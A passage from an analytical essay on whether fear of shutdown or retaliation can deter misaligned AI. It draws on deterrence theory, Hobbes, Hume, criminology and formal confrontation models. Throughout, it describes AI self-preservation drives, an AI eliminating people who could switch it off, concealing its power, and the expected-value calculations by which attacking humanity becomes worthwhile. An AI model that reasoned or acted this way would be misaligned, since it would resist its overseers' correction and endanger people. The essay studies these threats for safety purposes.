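# Whether self-preservation and fear of retaliation can keep powerful AI from harming humans

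## The argument and what deterrence requires

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it gains by it. Criminal law relies on it in part, and so did the nuclear strategy of the Cold War. Some people who think about artificial intelligence expect deterrence to work on AI agents too, meaning systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human supervision. Their main concern is misaligned AI, which pursues goals that the people responsible for it do not want. Such a system might have reason to harm humans. But if it wants to go on existing, or needs to in order to get anything done, it has something to lose, and that might keep it peaceful. Fear in this argument means that the system counts its own destruction as a loss when it compares plans, whether or not it feels anything.

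The idea that humans could control machines by switching them off is about as old as the field. In 1951, Alan Turing considered keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", a remark that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Deterrence adds the hope that the threat of being switched off will keep an AI from harming humans, so that no one has to switch it off.

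Written out, the argument runs:

1. The AI has goals that it can advance only over some time to come.
2. It must go on existing in order to advance them.
3. If it harms humans, they will retaliate by shutting it down or destroying it.
4. Therefore it will refrain from harming humans.

The three premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. The AI also has to believe the third premise, it has to stand to lose more than it would gain by harming humans, and it has to remain running if it behaves well.

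The common-sense version of the argument is that an AI strong enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to see that people fear anything much stronger than themselves, so it would forgo some powers even when they would be useful. Unlimited power would make it easier for an AI to manufacture paperclips (the stock example of a harmless-sounding goal), but it would also give people a reason to destroy the AI. Jane, an AI in Orson Scott Card's Ender novels, behaves this way. She effectively controls every computer on an interplanetary network, but takes care not to disturb human society much because people who learned the extent of her power would probably try to destroy her. However, part of her caution is hiding her power, and an AI that does this out of fear of humans is in some ways more dangerous than one that shows its power.

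### Why an AI would want to survive

The standard defence of the second premise comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example is a robot that wants only to win chess games. It has a utility function, a rule that gives each possible future a number, and it picks the action with the highest expected number. A future in which somebody has unplugged the robot contains no more chess, so it scores very low, and any action that makes unplugging less likely scores higher. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid being unplugged even if nobody programmed a survival instinct into it. Stuart Russell made the same point about fetching coffee ("you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead"),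 and the reasoning applies to almost any goal.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), which quotes Russell's line, describes a second, odder route to self-preservation. Suppose the people in charge want the agent to shut down. An agent that confuses progress towards a goal with reaching it will get some credit for each step towards shutdown, so it may do best by staying on and taking such steps indefinitely. This agent treats survival as an end in itself, while the chess robot treats it as a means. The difference matters to anyone hoping to threaten the robot, because it loses little if a copy goes on playing.

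Whether the usefulness of survival would lead an AI to resist shutdown is in dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, grants that staying alive helps with a wide range of goals but denies that this alone makes an AI likely to resist. An agent usually has several goals of different weight, and survival may serve one but conflict with another, such as respecting what humans want. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it on request. The case for resisting is weaker still if the AI's conduct would lead to catastrophe, since catastrophe would also set back many goals. An agent that cares about human preferences would also treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that something had gone badly wrong.

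Thorstad is right that the inference has a gap, but filling it does little to help the argument from deterrence. That argument is meant for AIs that don't care about people, and an AI that accepts shutdown because it cares about them doesn't need to be threatened.

Some researchers try to remove the wish to survive altogether. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid where a button lengthens the game. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, because a longer game yields more coins. Cullen and colleagues rewarded their agents so that they collected coins well in a game of any given length but chose at random between short and long games. Thorstad objects that this reduces performance, since an agent with more time could often do more good. It also means that a threat of shutdown would not deter the agent,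 which is indifferent to being shut down. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) goes further and defends an AI whose goal is to be switched off. The known worry is that such an AI would manipulate people into switching it off, and if they had promised to do so in response to harm, it could achieve its goal by causing harm.

### The motive works in both directions

The chess robot example also shows what is wrong with the argument. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagined a roboticist who reassures nervous onlookers that he can always unplug the robot. If the robot believes he will keep trying to do so, it acquires the subgoal of "permanently stopping the roboticist", and nothing in a utility function concerned only with chess counts against murder. So the desire to survive that makes an AI responsive to threats also gives it a motive to get rid of anyone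 who can carry them out. This is the central difficulty of the subject, and evidence that AIs want to survive cannot settle it, because that evidence equally supports an AI yielding to threats and an AI eliminating the people who could carry them out.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the pessimistic half of the argument. A misaligned agent faces some probability of shutdown and can confront humans, at a cost, to remove that risk. For any finite cost, a sufficiently far-sighted agent chooses confrontation, because it values the distant future almost as highly as the present and so gains more from survival than it loses from a one-off cost. The model gives no reason to think that every misaligned AI will be this far-sighted, and Thorstad's doubts about what goals AIs will have also apply to it.

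One proposed solution is a threat from a source the AI cannot attack. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes that AIs take seriously the possibility that they and humanity live in a simulation, whose overseer sees every plan and may end the whole simulation if an AI does harm. A human who shuts down one AI does not end the simulation, so the belief gives the AI no reason to resist shutdown. However, deterrence then depends entirely on how likely the AI thinks this scenario is, which the paper treats as something to measure.

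Omohundro still saw a role for threats. He recommended building AIs with cooperative goals and also subjecting them to laws and enforcement, modeled on those that usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm.

### What a threat needs

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear deterrence, distinguished brute force, which overcomes an opponent's strength, from coercion, which works on what the opponent wants. Jail can be either. It succeeds as brute force by keeping many criminals off the streets, but if its purpose is to frighten people out of crime, it succeeds when it holds few. Similarly, shutting down a dangerous AI is brute force and doesn't need the AI's cooperation, while the argument in this section concerns coercion, where the threat of shutdown is meant to make carrying it out unnecessary.

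Coercion works only if the target has something to lose and someone can both detect the offence and punish it. The target must also believe that offending would bring punishment (credibility) and that behaving well would avoid it (assurance). Each of these conditions is harder to meet with an AI than with a person.

Schelling noted that the threat of a collision does not deter an unmanned vehicle. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar point about legal penalties. AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so fines and prison would not obviously deter them. The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, whom Kolt cites, conclude that a penalty deters a robot only if its designers make its algorithm account for the penalty. Kolt thinks this could backfire. An agent that values its own money has a conflict of interest with its owner, and an agent that values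 its freedom has a reason to resist shutdown, as the chess robot does.

Harmful behavior by AI agents is hard to detect because of their speed and scale. They may act faster than people can follow and in ways people find unintuitive, and their owners often deploy them because they do the work better than a human checker could. Other AIs might monitor them, but Kolt observes that these carry the same risks.

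The ability to punish an AI and the credibility of the threat tend to weaken together. If a hospital or a bank depends on an AI, shutting it down hurts the institution, so the AI may reason that nobody will do it. *The Art of Commitment*, by Schelling, argues that a threat can deter even when carrying it out would hurt the threatener, provided the target believes it. In a 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro relayed the researcher Carl Shulman's suggestion for making such a threat believable. An agent could add to its own utility function a preference for retribution, even when retribution would hurt the agent itself, and let others see that it had done so. Humans cannot rewrite and display their motives like that, so this kind of credibility may be easier for AIs to achieve than for the people trying to deter them.

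Assurance is the condition that people most easily forget. The target of a threat must believe that it can avoid punishment by complying. Schelling wrote of such a target, "The prospect of certain death may stun him, but it gives him no choice." *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) also lists assurance among the requirements of deterrence. If an AI expects its developer to replace it next month however well it behaves, self-preservation gives it no reason to behave well.

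*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that the forbidden act must have a clear boundary, that the threatener must communicate it, and that the target must respond to incentives. An AI with muddled or very short-sighted aims might not meet the last condition. If it cared only about the next ten minutes, it would not be deterred by a punishment due tomorrow, though it would also have little reason to seize power.

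### Two things that resemble deterrence

People use "punishment" for both threats and penalties in training, but the two work differently. Developers train an AI partly by scoring its behaviour and adjusting its internal parameters so that low-scoring behaviour becomes rarer. If this succeeds, the system becomes disposed to leave people alone, and may remain so even when it expects no penalty. Deterrence leaves the system's dispositions as they are and changes what it expects to happen. A system restrained only by threats would therefore have no reason to hold back if it became convinced that nobody would check on it or punish it again.

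In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes an AI's motives, from option control, which shapes the choices available to it. He points out that societies use both against crime by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it unlikely to succeed. Lemley and Casey's encoded penalty combines the two, because designers would have to make the AI averse to the penalty before anyone could use it as a threat.

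Deterrence between states over AI is also a separate matter. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which a government that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The threat is to a government's interests, so even a perfectly stable arrangement would not show whether an AI, once built, would fear retaliation.

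### The break-even chance

A little algebra makes the conditions easier to compare. Let W be the value to the AI of a successful attack on humans, L the value of a failed one, S the value of keeping the peace, and p the chance of success as the AI estimates it. Attack pays if

pW + (1 − p)L > S.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(W − L) > S − L, and since success is worth more than failure, this is the same as

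p > (S − L) / (W − L).

The right-hand side is the break-even chance, at which attacking and keeping the peace are worth the same to the AI. A higher break-even chance makes humans safer.

Carlsmith's account of when an AI would "go rogue" has the same structure. His W consists of how much the AI wants the power it would gain and how much it dislikes what it must do to get it. He gives the example of an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and would then have to live on the run. At those odds, theft is worthwhile only if she values her present job less than the average of what she would get from success and from failure. A higher salary might therefore deter her as much as a longer prison sentence.

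For an AI, take W = 100, L = 0 and S = 40. The break-even chance is 40%. Suppose the AI then comes to expect that humans will shut it down even if it keeps the peace, so that S falls to 5. The break-even chance drops to 5%, and an attack with about a 9% chance of success becomes worth trying, even though the punishment for a failed attack has not changed. The table adds three more cases. All the numbers are invented.

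| Situation | W | L | S | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace is tolerable, failure means shutdown | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40% |
| The AI expects shutdown even if it behaves | 100 | 0 | 5 | 5% |
| A copy of the AI survives a failed attack | 100 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| Failure brings something worse than shutdown | 100 | −100 | 40 | 70% |
| Victory is worth little more than peace | 50 | 0 | 40 | 80% |

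The third row reflects Omohundro's point that systems will want to spread copies of themselves because losing any one copy then matters less. The fourth concerns marginal deterrence, which is how much a further penalty restrains an actor that already expects to suffer some penalty. Humans can face many penalties between a fine and death, but it is much less clear what a chess robot would regard as worse than never playing again.

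Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades the target that its attack would fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the target suffer for attacking. Denial lowers p, the chance that an attack succeeds, and punishment lowers L, the attacker's payoff if it fails. Between states, punishment can also lower W, the payoff from success, since a country that wins a war may still face sanctions. An AI that had disempowered everyone able to punish it would face no such penalty. Assurance raises S, the payoff from not attacking.

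The inequality simplifies the decision by treating it as a single choice made now, and it assumes an AI coherent enough to weigh its options in this way. It also leaves open the value of S, the AI's best peaceful option, on which the result depends most. Carlsmith thinks it is unclear whether going rogue would be rational for an AI that could not take over easily, partly because the peaceful alternative might be attractive enough. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* guesses that AIs would value their best peaceful option at very close to zero, because their values would hardly overlap with ours and humans would fail to commit credibly to sharing. If S is 1 and the other values are as in the first row, the break-even chance is 1%.

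## How human societies restrain violence

Most people never come near the break-even chance, because their peaceful lives are worth a good deal to them, an attack on a neighbour would probably end badly, and many would hate to do it in any case. People who expect fear to restrain a powerful AI often have this peace among humans in mind. Whether it supports their view depends on how much of it comes from fear, and on what makes that fear effective.

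### Equality does not bring peace by itself

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes, who lived through the English Civil War, gave the classic account of people without a government. He started from the claim that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger than others, but nobody is strong enough to be safe, because the weakest can kill the strongest "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". He thought minds were even more equal than bodies, because nearly everyone is satisfied with his own share of wisdom.

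Hobbes concluded that people who are vulnerable to each other will not leave each other alone. Equal ability gives them equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same field become enemies. Each knows that the other may try to take it, perhaps with friends, so it is reasonable to strike early and master as many people as possible, by force or trickery, until nobody left is a danger. Even someone who would be content with a small farm has to do this, because a few people enjoy conquest for its own sake, and anyone who only defends himself would not last long against them. Mutual vulnerability therefore produces a first-strike advantage, and it might do so between humans and AIs as well.

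For Hobbes, this war ends when there is "a common power to keep them all in awe", by which he meant a sovereign. Fear still does much to keep the peace, but people now fear a third party who can punish any of them, and they no longer need to attack each other to be safe. Hobbes listed fear of death as one of three passions that incline people to peace, along with desire for a comfortable life and hope of getting one by working. The last two concern the value of peace (S in the earlier inequality), and they would not incline someone who had no prospects to peace.

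Hobbes also counted as war the whole period in which people have no assurance that others will not fight, just as bad weather covers more than the hours when it rains. He argued that a person who gives up the right to attack while others keep theirs only makes himself prey. Promises do not solve this, in his view, because people keep them only out of fear of what will happen if they break them.

Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that nobody can give up the right to resist people who come to kill him, because no benefit could make up for losing it. Even a subject who has accepted a sovereign in exchange for safety may therefore fight once the sovereign wants him dead. The threat of death keeps him obedient only while he expects obedience to keep him alive. This is directly relevant to threatening an AI with shutdown.

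### Creatures too weak to resist

A century later, David Hume considered what would happen without the rough equality that Hobbes assumed. In *Of Justice*, part of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined a species living among humans that can reason but is so weak in body and mind that it could never make us feel its resentment, however badly we treated it. He thought that we would owe these creatures gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice, and that they could own nothing against our will. If we wanted something of theirs, they would have to hand it over at once, and only our kindness would restrain us.

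Hume argued that justice, by which he meant rules of property and fair dealing, exists because it is useful. He tested this by imagining circumstances in which the rules would serve no purpose. Nobody would bother with property if everything were as plentiful as air, or need promises if everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves. After a shipwreck, people grab whatever will keep them afloat, and nobody blames them. Ordinary life lies between these extremes, and there everyone gains from the rules. But the strong gain nothing by extending the rules to creatures that cannot resist, so on Hume's account they have no reason based on usefulness to do so.

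*Hume on Resentment* interprets Hume's creatures as rational enough to obey orders, surrender possessions and resent their position, yet neither parties to the conventions that create rights nor beneficiaries of them. Their intelligence and capacity to feel wronged do not help them, because they cannot punish those who wrong them.

Hume thought this described our relation to animals. He also wrote that Europeans' great superiority over the people he called "barbarous Indians" had tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position, and that they had then thrown off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity." This undermines the case for relying on kindness, which was the only check his argument had left on the powerful.

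In his other, more encouraging example, Hume observed that men, when united, were strong enough to deprive women of all property, and that in many nations they did. But he thought that women could commonly "break the confederacy" by winning over individual men. So a weaker group may not need to match the strength of a stronger one if the stronger group is divided and its members want something from the weaker. Hume also described justice spreading from the family to a society of several families, and then to separate societies that trade, as people come to depend on one another. He wrote that a being that needed nobody would be as incapable of justice as of conversation.

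Many people treat infants, animals and the very frail well even when they have no retaliation to fear. Hume's account allows for this kindness, which he would call humanity. But those who depend on it have no recourse when others stop showing it.

### How foragers deal with bullies

Hunter-gatherer bands usually have no police, courts or chiefs with real power, yet they keep aggressive men in check, mainly through alliances. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm spent much of his career on the evidence for this. It counts against Hobbes's belief that people without a government were at war, for which he cited the native peoples of America as living examples. Hobbes mentioned such alliances but made little of them.

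Boehm (2012), in *Costs and benefits in hunter-gatherer punishment*, presented ethnographic evidence on capital punishment among foragers. He was responding to a standard puzzle: if punishing a bully is dangerous and everyone gains when the bully is gone, each person should prefer to let somebody else do it. Many models therefore treat punishers as altruists, but Boehm argued that what foragers actually risk or lose by punishing does not necessarily fit that assumption.

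Killing is the last resort for restraining violence. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* describes a theory in which coalitions of weaker men intimidate, expel or kill domineering individuals, and are most likely to execute men with a history of selfish aggression. Lesser penalties vary with what people have to lose. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, a cross-cultural comparison, found that damage to reputation is a more common punishment in egalitarian societies and in those that do not store food. People there often depend on others for daily meals, so a bad reputation can leave them hungry. Fines and other material penalties are more common where families store food or keep livestock.

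The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks that these killings shaped human evolution. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (Wrangham, 2021) builds on Boehm's "execution hypothesis". On this account, bullied males began to form alliances and kill the dominant male at some point in the past few hundred thousand years. An alliance that could safely kill the most intimidating member of a group could kill anyone else in it, so theft, cheating and persistent selfishness also became dangerous. People then had to follow the group's norms to stay safe. Over thousands of generations, according to the theory, violent and selfish individuals left fewer descendants, and people evolved a conscience and a readiness to conform.

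This restraint depends largely on how safely a group can kill a bully. Chimpanzees sometimes kill adults of their own group, but Wrangham argues that they cannot plan it. Humans can talk, so they can agree on a target, pick a moment when he is off guard and act before he has gathered supporters. Wrangham doubts Boehm's suggestion that weapons made the difference, because sophisticated spears existed by 400,000 years ago, while the earliest signs that humans had become less aggressive date from about 300,000 years ago and arrows came much later. If he is right, the weak are protected more by their ability to conspire in secret than by their ability to hurt the strong, so a bully who could overhear every conversation in camp would be much harder to remove.

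The hypothesis has serious gaps, which Wrangham himself describes. Nobody knows how often people executed each other in the Pleistocene, and nobody has formally worked out when subordinates benefit from killing a dominant male, who might be useful to them. The ethnographic claim that bands without rulers restrain and sometimes kill bullies is much better supported than the claim that conscience originated this way.

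Even so, the hypothesis helps separate two effects of an execution. An execution deters the people who hear about it by frightening them. It also removes an aggressive man from the ancestry of later generations, whether or not anyone is frightened. The second effect is closer to training an AI than to threatening it. *The moral consequences of social selection* describes both effects in foraging bands, where capital punishment is the ultimate sanction and people control themselves through conscience.

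### Crime as a calculation

Large societies replaced the conspiracy of neighbours with police and courts, and economists have a simple model of how these deter. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an essay from 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of using the same time and resources in some other way. In this model criminals need not have unusual motives, and may simply face different costs and benefits. Writing Y for the gain from the crime, f for the punishment in money terms and p for the chance of conviction, the expected utility is

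EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

Here p is the chance of being caught, not the attacker's chance of success as in the previous section. If the offender cares only about the average amount of money, the formula reduces to Y − pf.

Suppose that a theft brings in 100 and the fine is 400. With a 10% chance of being caught, the thief can expect 100 − 40 = 60, so the theft pays. At 30%, he can expect 100 − 120 = −20, a loss. He breaks even at 25%. This assumes that he would otherwise earn nothing. If he could earn 30 by honest work in the same time, a 20% chance of being caught would deter him, because theft would then bring only 20 on average. Becker noted that a prison term also costs more to people who could earn more outside.

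Doubling the chance of conviction and halving the fine leaves the average fine unchanged, since 10% of 400 and 20% of 200 are both 40. But catching people requires police, judges and juries, while a larger fine costs the public almost nothing. If offenders cared only about averages, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those very harshly. Becker thought this reasoning might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of capture.

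People with judicial experience told Becker that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Early estimates for seven serious crimes, based on differences between American states, mostly supported this. Becker's model fits this finding only if offenders like risk. Someone who likes risk would rather face a 10% chance of losing 400 than a 20% chance of losing 200, so the smaller, more likely fine deters him more. Offenders may like risk, but a plainer explanation is that many act in haste, don't know what the sentence would be and give little weight to distant years in prison.

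If severe penalties deter people poorly because people are impulsive and badly informed, they might work better on an AI that correctly multiplies a penalty's severity by its probability, provided that anyone could find a penalty worse than shutdown.

### Being caught against being punished harshly

Research since Becker has mostly supported the judges. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed it in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters far more reliably than the severity of the punishment. He found little reason to think that lengthening already long prison sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost. Police can deter without arresting anybody, since officers standing where crimes usually happen make an offence look likely to fail, which is closer to deterrence by denial than by punishment. A later review by the economists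 Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary (2017) also found much stronger evidence that policing deters crime than that harsher sentences do. It found that decent legal jobs reduce crime too, as Becker's model predicts.

The death penalty ought to be the clearest test of marginal deterrence, since murderers already face decades in prison without it. In 2012, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed more than three decades of studies and concluded that they did not show whether capital punishment lowers the murder rate, raises it or has no effect. Most had not properly accounted for the prison sentences murderers would otherwise receive, and the studies relied on doubtful assumptions about how potential murderers estimate the risk of execution. Execution may still deter murder. But if researchers cannot detect the effect of adding death to a long sentence among humans, who clearly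 fear death, there is little basis for confidence that the corresponding penalty would deter an AI.

All these studies compare one level of enforcement with another, but on two well-known occasions enforcement nearly stopped. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the Danish police, and for the rest of the war Copenhagen had only an improvised, unarmed watch corps. Robbery and theft rose steeply. Fraud and embezzlement, where the victim usually knows who did it, rose much less. Montreal's police walked off the job on 7 October 1969. Within hours, robbers had held up several banks and crowds were looting downtown shops. Two people died before the provincial police and the army restored order.

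Neither episode isolates the effect of the police being absent. Wartime Copenhagen also had shortages and a black market, and some of the worst violence in Montreal grew out of a dispute between taxi drivers and a limousine company. But both cases make it hard to believe that conscience alone keeps a city safe. Fear of the police alone probably doesn't either, since most residents of both cities could have robbed somebody and did not.

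### How much of the restraint is fear?

Nobody can reliably estimate what share of human restraint comes from fear, partly because fear and conscience are hard to separate. Parents punish children until the children no longer need it, and an adult who has never considered stealing may still be influenced by threats he has forgotten. Becker's model includes a term for a person's willingness to break the law, which he expected education to reduce, but it does not explain where that willingness comes from.

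Conscience, habit and affection probably restrain most people from serious violence most of the time, while fear restrains a minority and limits what the rest will do when tempted. The minority matters more than its size suggests because, as Hobbes argued, even a few people who enjoy conquest force everyone else to arm against them. By restraining those few, punishment makes it safe enough for the others to behave well.

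An AI that needs deterring should be compared to a person who has no conscience and is held back only by fear, rather than to the average person. Many such people stay out of trouble, but they live in a society where nearly everyone around them is willing to report them, testify against them and lock them up, and where no such person is much stronger than a police officer.

### When the weaker side can no longer resist

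Relations between unequal groups come closest to showing what happens when fear disappears, because the stronger side has little to fear and no higher authority governs both. The removal of the Cherokees from the south-eastern United States is one of the best documented cases.

In the Treaty of Holston of 1791, the United States guaranteed the Cherokees all the land they had not ceded. It had practical reasons to offer terms. Some Cherokees were fighting American settlers, and kept fighting until 1794. Spain held Florida and Louisiana and could supply them, and the United States had fewer than four million people. By 1830 it had nearly thirteen million, Spain had left the region, and the Cherokees numbered fewer than twenty thousand. That year Congress passed the Indian Removal Act at President Andrew Jackson's urging. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee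 land, but Georgia ignored the ruling and Jackson did not enforce it. A small Cherokee faction signed a removal treaty in 1835, over the Cherokee government's objections. In 1838 soldiers rounded up the Cherokees and forced them west to what is now Oklahoma, and thousands died.

The Cherokees did much of what a weaker party might do to earn protection. They took up the settled farming that American officials urged on them, adopted a written constitution and won in court, but none of this was a substitute for the ability to resist.

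Breaking the treaties may have been a mistake even from the standpoint of American interests, as a defender of deterrence can point out, but the people who made it escaped most of the harm, and the later harm to the United States did nothing for the Cherokees. Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay on how to discourage AIs from robbing humans, attributes Jackson's decision to racist ideology and to a lack of police to keep settlers off Cherokee land. Guive argues that the decision left other tribes unwilling to trust American offers and so made later wars worse.

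Guive argues more broadly that shared law can protect the weak even when they could not defend themselves by force. The other forty-nine American states could easily defeat Alaska and divide its wealth, which he puts at about a trillion dollars. Guive thinks they leave it alone mainly because seizing it would make everyone else's property unsafe, and to a lesser extent out of affection for Alaskans. He does not trace respect for property to human nature, noting that the foragers Boehm described ridiculed, shunned and occasionally murdered hunters who would not share.

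The Alaska example shows that rough equality between any two parties is not strictly necessary. But it works because every other state can imagine being next. By contrast, few white Georgians in the 1830s thought that taking Cherokee farms put their own at risk. Guive accepts that a shared legal system matters, and counts colonial Tasmania as the most plausible case in which seizing everything served the conquerors' interests. He says the Tasmanians shared no institutions with the settlers and had no authorities who could negotiate for them.

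### What the human case depends on

Among humans, then, restraint rests on several conditions, and people rarely notice them because nearly everybody meets them.

**Rough equality** in strength helps restrain violence among people. No individual can defeat everyone else, so a lone attacker has a tiny chance of lasting success. Even a dictator depends on guards who could kill him. This restraint depends on the attacker's strength relative to the alliance that others would form in response, and it fails if they cannot form one.

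**Mortality.** A human attacker has one body and no copy of himself, so execution takes away everything he could still have done or enjoyed. He will also die within a few decades even if nobody kills him, so his enemies can choose to wait. But people who are dying, or who value a cause above their lives, are hard to deter.

**Dependence on others.** A man who killed all his neighbours would have no doctor, no customers and nobody to grow his food. So even if an ordinary person could defeat the rest of humanity, he would gain little from it. Hume's self-sufficient being would lack this reason for restraint.

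People usually gain power slowly, which gives others time to unite against them. A strong child takes years to become a strong adult, and an ambitious man has to recruit followers one at a time, so others can notice the threat and combine against him while they still outnumber him. But the warning doesn't help people who can't act on it. The Cherokees saw the United States outgrow them over forty years and could not stop it.

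**Shared norms.** When people agree on what counts as an offence, they also know when others will join them in punishing it, so nobody has to confront a bully alone. Potential offenders also know which acts will bring punishment and can expect to be left in peace if they avoid them. The Cherokees had a written assurance of being left in peace, but most of the people who could have enforced it sided against them.

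## An AI that could lose a fight with humanity

A person who attacks everyone else can expect to lose. An AI might one day have a fair chance of winning a fight with humanity but could also lose, perhaps because it runs in data centres that people can still cut off. Fear of retaliation is more likely to restrain this AI than one that is certain to win.

### When victory is doubtful

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the drives Omohundro described are less threatening in an AI that could plausibly defeat humanity but is not confident that it would. A lower chance of success makes humans safer both because an attack is more likely to fail and because the AI has less motive to launch one.

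In the earlier example, victory is worth 100 to the AI, peace 40 and defeat nothing. An AI with a 30% chance of winning expects 30 from an attack, so it keeps the peace. The chance of disaster is then zero, not the 30% we would get by assuming that the AI attacks regardless. Once its chance of winning passes 40%, it attacks, and the chance of disaster jumps from zero to 40%. A modest gain in strength could therefore make an AI much more dangerous. The AI also acts on its own estimate of its strength, so an overconfident one might start a war and lose it.

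Shulman thought the most important factor was how much the AI expects to get from cooperating compared with successful and failed aggression. If people cannot build reliably safe AIs, he suggested, they might still build ones whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy, and credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by force. An AI that wants one warehouse full of paperclips might get nearly everything it wants in exchange for its work. If it values peace at 95, victory at 100 and defeat at 0, it needs a more than 95% chance of winning before attacking is the better choice.

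In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that even an AI with a modest goal, such as making a million paperclips, would always have some use for more resources, because it could never be quite certain that it had counted correctly. But an AI that could lose a fight with humanity would have little reason to fight for those resources, since it would be risking nearly everything to remove a tiny doubt.

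A more serious objection is that victory may be worth far more to an AI than peace. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) concedes that trying to disempower humanity has expected costs, but replies that the benefits would be very high and that a sufficiently superior AI would find the attempt easy. An AI that might lose would not find it easy, but the benefits could still be large enough to justify the risk. If victory is worth 10,000 and peace is still worth 40, any chance of winning above 0.4% justifies an attack. Shulman's argument is therefore reassuring about AIs with modest goals, but much less so about AIs that can always use more resources.

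### The risk of shutdown in peacetime

The value of peace also depends on how long the AI expects it to last. Denis Saklakov modelled this in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. His AI receives a reward r at each step for continuing its work. It discounts the future by a factor γ, so if γ = 0.99, a reward at the next step is worth 99% of the same reward now. At each step there is a fixed chance d that humans shut it down for good.

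The AI can confront humans at any time. Confrontation costs it that step's reward and a further amount C, but it always succeeds, and afterwards the AI collects r at every step with no risk of shutdown. Because nothing in the model changes from one step to the next, the AI does best either by attacking immediately or by never attacking. The two policies are worth

peace: r / (1 − γ(1 − d))

attack: γr / (1 − γ) − C.

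With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and no risk of shutdown, peace is worth 1/0.01 = 100. A 1% risk of shutdown at each step reduces that to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or 50.25. The risk roughly halves the value of peace because it discounts the future by the same amount as the AI's own discounting. Victory is worth 99, which is 48.75 more than peace. Saklakov concludes that the AI will attack unless its losses from fighting exceed 48.75, nearly half the value of victory.

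The AI in Saklakov's model cannot lose, but the model is easy to extend to an AI that can. Suppose that fighting does not itself reduce the AI's reward, and that a failed attack leaves the AI with nothing. The AI then breaks even when its chance of winning equals the value of peace divided by 99. Saklakov also assumes that the AI earns the same reward after taking over as before. The last column of the table is for an AI that earns ten times as much per step after winning.

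| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of peace | Break-even chance | Break-even chance if victory brings ten times the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Attack never pays | 10% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 92% | 9% |
| 1% | 50 | 51% | 5% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% | 0.9% |

In this model, a heavier threat of shutdown makes an AI more dangerous rather than better behaved, because good behavior doesn't reduce the threat. At a 10% risk of shutdown per step, a well-behaved AI can expect so little future reward that fighting is worthwhile even with a one-in-ten chance of winning. To raise the break-even chance of winning from 9% back to 51%, humans would have to penalize fighting by about 41 steps' worth of reward, whether the AI won or lost.

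So the threat of shutdown deters an AI only to the extent that shutdown depends on what the AI does. This is hard to arrange because overseers make mistakes. If a monitoring system wrongly shuts down a well-behaved AI once in every hundred steps, the AI faces the same 1% risk per step as if humans shut it down at random. Stricter monitoring may catch more real plots, which makes an attack less likely to succeed, but if it also raises more false alarms, the AI gains less by staying peaceful, and which effect is larger depends on the monitor.

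Impatient AIs have less reason to attack. If attacking loses the AI only the present step's reward, and the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, Saklakov's AI attacks only if γ is above about 0.91. An AI with γ = 0.5 doesn't attack even when it has a 50% chance of shutdown at every step, because it cares most about the present step's reward, which it would lose by attacking. Saklakov notes that such an AI might also be of little use for long projects.

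Saklakov's broader claim, that nearly every misaligned AI will have a positive incentive to confront humans, goes further than his own figures support. He bases it on theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed that for most reward functions the best policy avoids shutdown. But avoiding shutdown may mean giving up a lot of reward, and in one of Saklakov's examples a very patient AI leaves humans alone because it would lose 50 steps' worth of reward by fighting. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) gives the pessimistic view some support by proving that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Because this result holds often rather than always, deterrence could still work if the AI stood to lose enough.

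### What an AI has to lose

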